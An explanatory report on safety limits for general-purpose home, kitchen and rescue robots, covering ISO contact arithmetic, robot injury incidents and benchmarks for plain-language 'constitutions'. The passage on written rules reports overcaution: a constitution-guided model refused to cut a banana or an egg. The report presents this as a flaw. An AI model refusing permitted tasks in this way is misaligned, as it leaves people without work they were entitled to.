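# Safety limits for general-purpose robots in homes, kitchens and disaster response, and whether they can be set today

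## What a general-purpose robot is and what a safety line for it could mean

A general-purpose robot takes instructions in ordinary language and attempts whatever physical task they describe. The same robot might cook dinner, help an old man out of his chair and, at least in principle, search a collapsed building. A safety line here means any stated limit on what a robot may do, or on which robots a company may release, that is meant to prevent physical injury to people. Engineers have long known how to draw such lines for machines with a single fixed job, but it is unclear what a line for a general-purpose robot would consist of. Some people argue that nobody can draw one until it is clear what these robots can do.

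### Robots without a fixed job

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a "generalist robot" as an AI system with a body that uses a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, such as vision, touch and joint position, to change something in the world. The definition does not depend on shape. It includes a wheeled cart with two arms that accepts free-form instructions and excludes a humanoid that performs one rehearsed dance.

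Most working robots are not general-purpose. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describes them as single-purpose units that repeat a task such as spray-painting cars. The engineer who installs a factory arm knows the part, the tool, the arm's path and who is allowed near it, and can fence it off from everyone else. A robot vacuum works without a fence, among children and pets, in rooms its maker never saw. This is tolerable because it is light, low and slow and carries only dust.

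A general-purpose robot works in the same surroundings as a robot vacuum but has arms that can lift a pan of oil. When it leaves the factory, nobody knows what it will later be holding or who will be standing next to it. The user chooses the task and may choose a bad one. Sinha and colleagues point out that training a robot to follow free-form commands also creates more opportunities for abuse, from a resident idly testing whether it will do something slightly dangerous to an attacker who wants to hurt somebody.

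### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone in an armchair asks the robot to bring a hot drink. Software first turns the sound into words and the words into a goal. The person has said which drink to bring and to whom, but much of the goal is unstated, such as keeping the mug upright and not carrying it over a baby.

The next stage is perception, in which the robot uses its cameras and other sensors to estimate what is in the scene: a mug on the counter with its handle to the left, a person in the chair, a child on the rug. The images may not show everything that matters for safety. For example, tea that has stopped steaming can still scald. Planning then breaks the goal into steps: go to the counter, grip the handle, lift, take a route around the rug, offer the mug handle first. The robot starts moving only at the control stage, which turns each step into motor commands many times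 a second and corrects for slips and loss of balance.

In older designs, engineers wrote or trained a separate program for each of these stages. Now a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, handles much of the process from request to movement. In some robots it interprets the request and writes a plan, which other software carries out. In others, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers commonly make one by taking a model that already relates pictures to text and training it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, until it produces movement commands much as it used to produce words. The newest designs add a world model, a component that predicts how a scene will change. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, describes this combination as an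 emerging pattern in the industry and says it represents physical rules better. Sinha and colleagues note that many of these models are too large to run on the robot itself. Robots that use them therefore depend on a network connection to a data centre, which can also fail.

This arrangement affects where a safety check can go. If the stages are separate, a second program can read the plan and reject it before the robot moves. If one model runs straight from images to movement, there may be no plan to read, so the check has to be on the instruction or the motion. Even a readable plan doesn't guarantee that the robot will carry it out properly. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips and then crushes the chips with its grip. They also describe robots that produce a plausible plan but take actions that contradict it.

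### How many robots there are, and who steers them

Market analysts count humanoids, robots with roughly a human shape, so humanoid shipments are the closest thing to a measure of this field. The measure is rough because some general-purpose robots are not humanoid and many humanoids do very little. Counterpoint's latest count is more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since the start of the year, as reported on December 4 in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

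Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 by one firm, more than 22,000 by Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 by a Chinese industry alliance that included only Chinese vendors. For the full year, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000. On Counterpoint's figures, reaching 82,000 would require nearly three times as many shipments in the fourth quarter as in the third.

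How the robots are used matters more here than how many there are. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. At most 3% went to everything else, and the breakdown has no category for housework or disaster response. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Zhou's total is well above Omdia's, so the estimate deserves some caution, but it is consistent with IDC's (2026) finding that performances, education, data collection and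 guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments.

The best-known home robot is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. SwitchBot, a competitor, has announced a cheaper household robot. By the spring of 2026, 1X was making NEOs at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The Robot Report writes that NEO is supposed to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For harder chores, the owner can book a session in which, in the words of 1X, an expert from the company "can remotely supervise its actions". Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, says more directly that NEO will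 not be able to work fully autonomously at first and that operators will steer it.

1X has not specified which functions will run without a person, as OODA Loop observes, so there is no figure for how much of the work people will steer. Makers' videos are little help. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from Token Runner, a small independent site, checked ten of them in late October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site could not check the last. In commercial food service, at least one maker does claim autonomy. *Global Commercial Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work*, a company press release carried by AAP, describes KEENON's humanoids preparing drinks and serving customers without remote control at a trade event showcase.

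The missing figure matters for safety because a remote operator supplies judgment. For example, an operator who sees a crawling child through the robot's cameras can stop the robot. A thousand hours without an incident under remote control are therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe on its own.

### Homes, kitchens and disaster sites

Homes, commercial kitchens and disaster sites make different demands on the same machine.

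| | Home | Commercial kitchen | Disaster site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present | Residents and visitors, some of them very young or frail, with no training | Trained staff in a cramped space | Injured or trapped people who cannot move away, and rescuers |
| What the robot handles | Anything in the house, from laundry to medicine | Knives, hot oil, cleaning chemicals, food for strangers | Rubble, cutting tools, human bodies |
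| Who is in charge | Whoever is speaking, possibly a child or a guest | An employer, through a manager | An incident commander, if communications work |
| If the robot does nothing | Usually a chore waits | Usually an order is late | Someone may die |

These settings overlap. A home kitchen has most of the dangers of a restaurant kitchen, but the people using it have none of the training. A care home is both a home and a managed workplace, and a robot there can get instructions from residents or managers. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 in which a resident asks a robot for a bath, "nice and toasty". A temperature that one adult enjoys can burn another whose skin is thin or who feels heat poorly, and the resident giving the order may be the person least able to judge whether the water is too hot.

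The bottom row also has exceptions. Stopping does not make a kitchen safe when a pan of oil is smoking beside the robot, and it does not help an owner who is lying on the floor after a fall. At a disaster site, people are normally in danger before the robot arrives, so any limit that stops the robot leaves them in danger.

### Hazard, severity and risk

Hazard, severity and risk have stricter meanings in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a kettle of boiling water, whether or not anybody gets hurt. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with likelihood, so a frequent small injury and a rare terrible one can both be serious risks.

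Frequency alone is a poor guide to safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot bumps an adult's shin once in every 100 trips across a room and spills boiling water on a child once in every 100,000. The bump happens a thousand times as often, but most people would want the spill fixed first. How many bruises equal one bad scald is a value judgment that measuring the robot can't settle.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. Most might be harmless, such as putting a sock in the wrong drawer. The share that injures someone depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

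Another relevant quantity is baseline risk, the harm to be expected if the robot does nothing. In a tidy living room, baseline risk is close to zero, so almost any danger from the robot increases the total. For a survivor trapped under a collapsed building, the baseline may be near-certain death, so a robot that injures them while pulling them out can still reduce the total harm.

### A kettle, a toddler and four kinds of line

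People who ask for a safety line can mean quite different things. A robot might, for example, carry a kettle of freshly boiled water from the kitchen to the dining table, past a toddler sitting on the floor.

The line might be **a bound on physical quantities**, such as the arm's maximum speed, the maximum force on contact, or the minimum distance from any person. Sinha and colleagues describe physical safety, in its formal version, as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. Anyone with the right instrument can check such a bound, and it applies whatever the robot's purpose. But the robot with the kettle could obey every limit and still cause harm. It could walk slowly, keep its arm under the speed cap, and pass 40 centimetres from the child, where the rule requires 30. If the toddler then grabbed its leg and the kettle tipped, the boiling water would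 injure the child even though the robot had never pressed on them. Limits on speed, force and distance don't distinguish a kettle of boiling water from a kettle of cold water.

A bound could sensibly require more distance between hot liquids and small children, but the robot would have to recognise both before it could apply the number. The bound would then have become **a rule about actions in context**, such as "do not carry scalding liquid within a young child's reach". The robot in the example broke this rule with its first step past the toddler, before anything spilled. A robot could just as easily keep the rule and break the bound. It could wait until a parent has carried the child out of the room, then hurry to the table and strike another adult with its elbow at twice the permitted speed. Sinha and colleagues think physical safety cannot be cleanly separated from what they call semantic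 safety, the common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and mean. They place the two on a spectrum according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. They also consider a complete list of the common-sense constraints infeasible, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to write the rules down.

A maker or regulator could avoid some of that difficulty with **a restriction on where and for what the robot is used**. This is usually called an operating domain, meaning the stated places, people, tasks and conditions for which someone has shown the robot to be safe. If the domain is adults-only households, the robot with the kettle crossed the line as soon as it began work in a home with a toddler, however gently it moved. NEO lets its owner mark rooms or areas as "no go" zones. 1X offers these for privacy, but they could also keep a robot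 away from a stove. Restrictions make a robot less useful, since one that may not touch hot liquids cannot bring anyone a hot drink. They also have to work when a household's circumstances change, such as when grandchildren stay for the weekend in an adults-only home.

Finally, the line might be **a standard of proof before release**, which applies to the decision to sell the robot rather than to any single movement. A regulator might require a maker to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the robot scalds someone less than once in ten million trips with hot liquid. A robot could carry kettles for years without touching, splashing or frightening anybody and still not meet the standard, because nobody had run the tests. A robot that passed without cheating could still scald a toddler the next day, because a requirement stated as a rate permits some accidents. The evidence also has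 to come from the robot as people will use it at home. If a remote operator steered it during the tests, the results apply only to the robot and operator together.

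## Limits on force, speed and distance

Limits on physical quantities are the oldest safety limits for robots and the ones with the most numbers, which come from factories. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for protecting people who work near collaborative robots, which are arms built to work beside people without a fence. ISO has since merged it into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in a revision that took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

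The specification gives engineers two main options. They can make the robot keep far enough away to stop before it touches anyone, or they can let it touch people but limit how hard. Both rely on arithmetic that also works for a robot in a kitchen.

### Stopping before contact

The separation distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it and a person walking towards it meet. Call the person's speed h, the robot's speed r, the reaction time of the sensors and software t, and the braking time b. The distance is then

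S = h(t + b) + rt + B + C + Z

B is how far the robot travels while braking. C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. Z is measurement error, the uncertainty about where the person and the robot are. If nobody has measured the person's speed, engineers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes in 0.5, the terms are:

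| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) | 1.28 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 × 0.3 | 0.30 m |
| Braking, at a steady rate | 1 × 0.5 ÷ 2 | 0.25 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 2.03 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person, who covers 1.28 m while the robot detects them and stops. The 0.2 m margin is lenient. For a scanner that covers a horizontal plane near the floor, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on placing such sensors, adds at least 0.85 m for an outstretched arm. That alone would bring the total to about 2.7 m. The calculation also assumes that the robot can stop in half a second without falling over, which is hard for a two-legged robot.

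American kitchen designers usually recommend an aisle about 1.1 m wide for one cook and 1.2 m for two. A robot that needs 2 m of clearance could not pass anyone in either aisle. It would also have to stop whenever someone came within 2 m, so in a small kitchen it would stop whenever someone walked in.

Slowing the robot to 0.35 m/s shortens the required distance to about 1.1 m, assuming it brakes equally hard. Even near zero speed, the formula gives 0.68 m, because the person can still walk 0.48 m during the reaction time and the margin stays the same. A robot following only this rule therefore could not hand anyone a cup while moving.

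The figure of 1.6 m/s is for a walking adult. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the total to about 3.2 m. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is the draft revision of ISO 13482, the standard for robots that serve people outside factories. It cites ISO 13855 with a footnote saying that readers should consider whether that standard's data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

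### Limiting the force of a collision

A robot that works within arm's reach of people needs limits on contact instead. ISO/TS 15066 treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. The robot and the body part are two masses that collide and then move together. Their combined effective mass is

μ = 1 ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

where m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ that of the robot. The energy of the collision, ½μv², goes into squeezing the spring, which holds F²/2k when the force reaches F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

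v = F/√(μk)

For an adult's chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm, an effective mass of 40 kg and a limit of 280 N for brief contact. If a 30 kg robot, about the mass of 1X's NEO, walks into someone's chest, the combined effective mass is 17.1 kg. The calculated force reaches the limit at a speed of 280/√(17.1 × 25,000), or about 0.43 m/s. People usually walk at 1.2 to 1.4 m/s. At 1 m/s the calculated force is about 655 N, more than twice the limit.

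The same calculation gives quite different speeds for other parts of the body. The limits below come from ISO/TS 15066, and the last column shows the formula's result for the 30 kg robot.

| Body region | Limit for steady pressing | Limit for brief contact | Highest speed for a 30 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.33 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.53 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
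| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | none | none |
| Face | 65 N | none | none |

The hand allows the highest speed because it is light and moves out of the way. A shin is stiff and hardly moves because it has the weight of the body behind it.

These speeds are relative to the person, and a maker can control only how fast the robot moves. If someone walks at 1.2 m/s into a robot that is standing still, the model predicts a force of nearly 800 N on the chest.

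The speed limit also depends on how much of the robot counts as moving. The specification's simplified formula for effective mass is half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the robot is carrying, which suits an arm bolted to a bench. Using this formula for the whole walking robot would raise the chest limit to 0.54 m/s, but a walking robot's full mass contributes to the collision, so 0.43 m/s is more cautious. If the robot stands still and swings only a 4 kg arm holding a 1 kg object, the effective mass is 3 kg and the arm may move at about 1.06 m/s.

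The worked example leaves out padding, which acts as a second, softer spring in front of the body. In principle, padding could keep the force under 280 N with the 30 kg robot walking at 1 m/s. But it would have to compress by about 5 cm, so the robot's whole front would need padding considerably thicker than that.

Small, hard contacts require the robot to move more slowly still. The specification caps pressure as well as force, at 240 N/cm² for brief contact with the breastbone. A force of 280 N would exceed that cap on any area smaller than about 1.2 cm², such as a metal knuckle or the corner of a tray. The brief-contact limits also assume that the person can recoil. If a wall or worktop is behind them, the motors may keep pushing, and the limit for the chest drops to 140 N.

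Combining the two methods would give a usable speed rule for a 30 kg home robot. The robot could move at 1 m/s when nobody is within about 2 m. When somebody is, its limit would be 0.43 m/s, or 0.23 m/s to protect shins. Crossing a 4 m kitchen with somebody nearby would then take 9 to 17 seconds instead of 4, which many owners would probably accept.

### Where the body limits come from

The limits are based mainly on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the force until each person said it was starting to hurt. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are the 75th percentile of those readings. Taken literally, this means that about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a separate review of 188 sources. For brief contact, the specification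 doubles the limits for steady contact, because studies found that people can tolerate at least twice as much in a short impact.

ISO wrote the specification for workplaces, with adult workers in mind. They are mostly in reasonable health, have had some training and know that the robot is there. A bump that briefly hurts such a person, and leaves a bruise at worst, may be acceptable, but that is a value judgment about people who are paid to work near the robot.

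The head is an exception because the specification limits steady contact with the forehead and face but sets no limits for brief contact. It requires engineers to prevent any contact with the skull, face, eyes, ears and throat wherever reasonably practicable. Pain would be a poor guide to safe limits here, since a blow can injure the brain without hurting the skin much. In a factory, an engineer can often comply by keeping the robot's arm below shoulder height. That doesn't work in a home, where someone may be kneeling at a cupboard or lying on a sofa, and where a five-year-old's face is about level with an adult's waist.

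ISO/TS 15066 has no equivalent table for children, and putting a child's weight into the adult formula makes the result less safe. With an assumed effective mass of 10 kg for a small child's chest and the adult values for stiffness and force, the permitted speed rises from 0.43 to 0.65 m/s, because a lighter body is easier to push away. The formula can protect a child only if it uses a lower force limit and a child's stiffness, and those measurements are missing. Car-safety engineers have injury limits for child-sized crash-test dummies, but these are meant to predict serious injury, and a robot should stay far below them.

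Even a good measurement of pain would not be enough to set force limits for frail people, because thin skin can tear and brittle bones can break in someone who feels little. A push that a factory worker would barely notice can also topple an unsteady person and injure them in the fall. The ISO 13482 draft defines a hazardous force as one "that creates an unacceptable risk". This definition contains no number, so someone still has to work out what force is hazardous for an 85-year-old.

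*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Recent work in that area has moved towards better collision avoidance, joints that give way and fault-tolerant control systems. These make collisions rarer or softer, but they don't establish how soft a collision must be to be safe for a toddler.

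### Robots that hit people

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. Children were standing close to the robot without clear barriers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and that nobody has established why it kicked him. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed but criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

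In an earlier and worse case, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip on November 12, 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The girl's mother, who had watched the security footage, said that the robot took two steps forward under staff control and swung its leg while her daughter stood still. The family later settled with the operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

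The news magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) covers both incidents in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), along with a third in Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path during a show and knocked over an elderly person, causing soft-tissue bruising. The magazine reports that none of the three places had a physical barrier. Robots have also hit people who work with them. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a December 2025 test in which a G1 kicked an engineer while imitating human movements.

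These reports can't be used to estimate how often robots hurt people, because nobody counts the shows that end without an injury. They do show that the factory limits would have applied if anyone had used them. If a kicking leg has an effective mass of 3 kg, again an assumed figure, the limit for an adult's abdomen allows a foot speed of about 1.3 m/s, which is walking pace and slow for a kick. No impact to the girl's face would have been permitted. A separation distance of 2 m, plus the length of the leg, would have kept both children out of reach.

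A manager at another amusement park, whom 中国新闻周刊 quotes under the pseudonym Huang Nan, said the usual precautions are a stage or a rope and someone to keep watch, all voluntary. Huang asked what the safe distance is and said nobody has answered. The arithmetic gives a reasonable answer for an adult spectator, but these venues had no obligation to apply it.

A person was steering the robot in the Xiangyang case, and the misjudgment was human rather than the software error people usually worry about with general-purpose robots. A speed or distance limit built into the robot would have worked whether a person or software gave the command, which is an advantage over rules that require judgment.

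### An allegation about strength

A lawsuit in the United States raises the question of how strong such a robot should be. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

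According to Futurism's summary of the complaint, Gruendel warned that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also alleges that one robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Notebookcheck reports that Figure told reporters it had dismissed him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. This coverage dates from the first days of the case, when no court had tested either side's account.

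If the robot can break a human skull, as claimed, it can exert far more force than the collaborative limits allow. In experiments on cadavers, breaking the forehead took several thousand newtons, while the steady limit is 130 N. But a robot need not use all the force it is capable of. A maker can limit force by fitting weak motors, or fit strong ones and rely on software to restrain them. Weak motors are safer because they still limit force if the software fails.

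Some useful tasks need more force than the table allows. A 70 kg adult weighs about 690 N. The steady limits are 210 N for the back and 220 N for the thighs, so a robot that held someone at those two places and kept to the table could carry only 430 N, too little to lift the person off the floor. ISO meant the table for accidental contact, and nurses exert larger forces on patients every day by spreading the load and watching how the patient responds. The ISO 13482 draft accordingly treats collisions and intended physical contact under separate headings. A robot that lifts people would need one limit for bumping into them, a higher one for holding them, and a reliable way to tell which it is doing.

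### Knives, kettles and dropped pans

Contact limits deal with the robot's own body, but much of the danger in a kitchen comes from what the robot is holding. Pressing a knife against someone's skin with 10 N is well within the force limit for every part of the body in the table. If the edge is 0.01 mm wide and touches the skin along 5 cm, the pressure is 2,000 N/cm², many times the pressure limit. The pressure limit therefore covers knives in principle, but a force sensor in the wrist measures only the 10 N. The robot also has to detect that it is holding a knife and which way the edge faces.

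A factory engineer can cover or blunt the arm's one tool in advance, and the revised ISO 10218 includes guidance on such tools, but nobody can do the same for everything a general-purpose robot might pick up.

These limits do not cover burns from hot liquid, such as the water in the kettle carried past the toddler. How badly a liquid burns depends on its temperature, how long it stays on the skin and how thick the skin is. The ISO 13482 draft refers to a standard on touching hot surfaces and has a clause headed "Extreme temperatures", but limiting the temperature of the robot's casing does not prevent burns from soup it spills.

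These limits also don't cover dropped objects. When the 30 kg robot bumps an adult's chest at the force limit, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules. A 3 kg pot that falls 1 m lands with about 29 joules, nearly 20 times as much, and may land on a child's head. The robot could be standing still when its grip fails, in which case a speed limit on its arm would make no difference.

A robot can also injure someone without touching them and without dropping or spilling anything. It might leave a gas ring on, put drain cleaner in a lemonade bottle, or lay a bread knife at the edge of a low table. By the time a child finds the knife, the robot may be two rooms away, well beyond any separation distance.

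## Harm that depends on context, in kitchens and homes

Contextual harm depends on what the objects are, who the people are and what they need, as well as on where the objects and people are. A bread knife within a child's reach is one example. Sinha and colleagues give several others. A robot might serve peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them, hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or mix bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is another example.

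The information a robot needs varies from case to case. An allergic guest looks like any other guest, so somebody has to tell the robot about the allergy. A whole blueberry can block a one-year-old's airway, but one cut into quarters is an ordinary snack. Bleach and ammonia are both common in cleaning products but give off toxic gas when mixed, so the robot needs to know what is already in a bucket before pouring either one in. A metal cup can spark in a running microwave but is harmless in a dishwasher.

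### Kitchen hazards at home and in restaurants

Kitchens combine many of these hazards in a small space. Water will put out a burning paper towel, but it is dangerous to throw on burning oil. Frying oil is usually at 170 to 190°C, so water that lands in it boils at once, expands to more than a thousand times its volume and sprays oil across the room. Water at 60°C can seriously burn an adult's skin in about five seconds and a small child's in about one, so hot soup needs more care when a child is at the table. A knife is fine on a chopping board, but under the suds in a sink it may cut the next person who reaches in.

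Food codes already set numerical limits for some of these harms in restaurants. American codes generally require cooks to heat chicken to 74°C and keep hot dishes at 57°C or above. A robot with a probe thermometer could follow those rules at least as reliably as a tired cook. The United States also officially lists nine major allergens, and the European Union lists fourteen. A restaurant robot would work from a fixed menu with known ingredients, and the order ticket would include any allergy the customer had mentioned. People can write contextual limits for this part of the job today because most of the rules already exist for human cooks.

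The robot still has to follow the rules. If it stirs a peanut sauce and then puts the same ladle into a nut-free curry, it has served peanuts to the customer who asked for none. Hygiene rules pose the same difficulty, because a chopping board that held raw chicken can look clean. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that such rules depend on what happened earlier and that a robot may lose track when its task changes. They imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, stops halfway through rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth may hide wet paint even if the robot's task record lists it as "cleaned". They describe one existing test with a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool, but the test's simulator gives the software a label for each contaminated tool,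 which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

Homes have the same hazards but fewer written records. Leftovers are kept in unlabelled tubs, and a guest may mention an allergy only when the food is served, or not at all. A restaurant can keep small children out of its kitchen, but at home they are often in the way.

A robot can complete a kitchen task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recordings of simulated robots against written safety conditions after each run. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one condition, according to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Those kitchens had no people in them, and the conditions did not cover heat damage or real spills, so the test left out most of the hazards described above.

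### Rules in plain language

Foundation models can interpret a rule such as "do not hand hot coffee to a child", which earlier programs could not. A robot's maker can now write such rules in ordinary language and place them at the start of the model's instructions, in a document researchers call a constitution. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises an argument by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford that constitutions should be one of three defences. The other two are training data that includes information about safety and checks at several stages of the robot's software.

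Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used AI models to identify dangers that a person writing a constitution by hand would have to anticipate. The Google DeepMind team started with images of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator produced the altered picture. The model then wrote a context for the scene, several instructions that would be harmless or harmful in that context, and a rule to prevent the harm. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

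The team combined these rules into constitutions. In some versions, they added a rule only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. A model then looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to allow for them. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. This allows the surgery, but it also replaces a prohibition with an instruction to weigh harms against each other, which the robot may do badly.

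Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test the constitutions. Its cases come from the altered pictures, invented dilemmas and injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one case, a 68-year-old woman wants something from the top shelf of her closet, and the instruction is to stand on the very edge of a chair. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of its answers that match people's.

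The best constitution's score of 84.3% is the average of two tests. In the normal test, the constitution raised the score of the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 83.6% to 87.7%. In the other test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad, and the constitution raised its score from 33.6% to 80.9%. The rules therefore helped much more when the model's judgment had been corrupted. Even the small gain in the normal test may be overstated, because the model answered a vaguer question when it had no constitution. Asimov's three laws, which are only a few sentences long, scored 85.1% in that test. The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so few owners would read it.

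Written rules can also forbid too much. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution required care with fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard that classification as a moral judgment on which people disagree rather than a plain mistake. They conclude that no perfect constitution exists, and want people to review and edit each one for the place where the robot will work.

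### Recognising danger in words, pictures and video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. The researchers used hospital reports to generate 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and also made 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a robot's body, such as the maximum weight it can lift.

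One written scenario comes from a real report of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury, rate its severity, and classify a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother immediately, as removing the danger, reducing it, increasing it or making no difference. Five people answered the same questions about each scenario, and the team dropped scenarios on which they disagreed too much. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes cases in which reasonable people differ, and a home robot will face many such cases.

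GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, picked the right injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They did worse at predicting what an action would do, with a top score of 74%. They also did worse on video, where the gap in accuracy was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In the image test, models had to point to objects they could safely handle under a stated rule, and they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These weaker results are more relevant to robots, which work from camera images and have to choose actions.

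In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's task and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let the robot resume once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

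Google DeepMind is more cautious in its terms of use. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A strict reading would rule out most cooking, as well as carrying a kettle past a toddler.

### Contextual rules on real robots

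A few teams have tried contextual rules on physical robots. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), researchers gave a robot arm a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks it if it would break a limit. The limits depended on what the arm was holding, and the researchers tried a dry sponge, a cup of water, a lit candle and a knife. For instance, a full cup should go around a laptop, while a sponge can safely pass over it. Tsai and colleagues report that the same approach also stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

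The experiment shows that a rule about water or metal can change how a robot arm moves, but the conditions were easy. The researchers already knew the shapes of the robot and the objects it held, and they built a map of each scene from 50 to 200 images. Nothing moved unless the robot moved it, whereas in a home, a toddler moving things around would make the map inaccurate within seconds.

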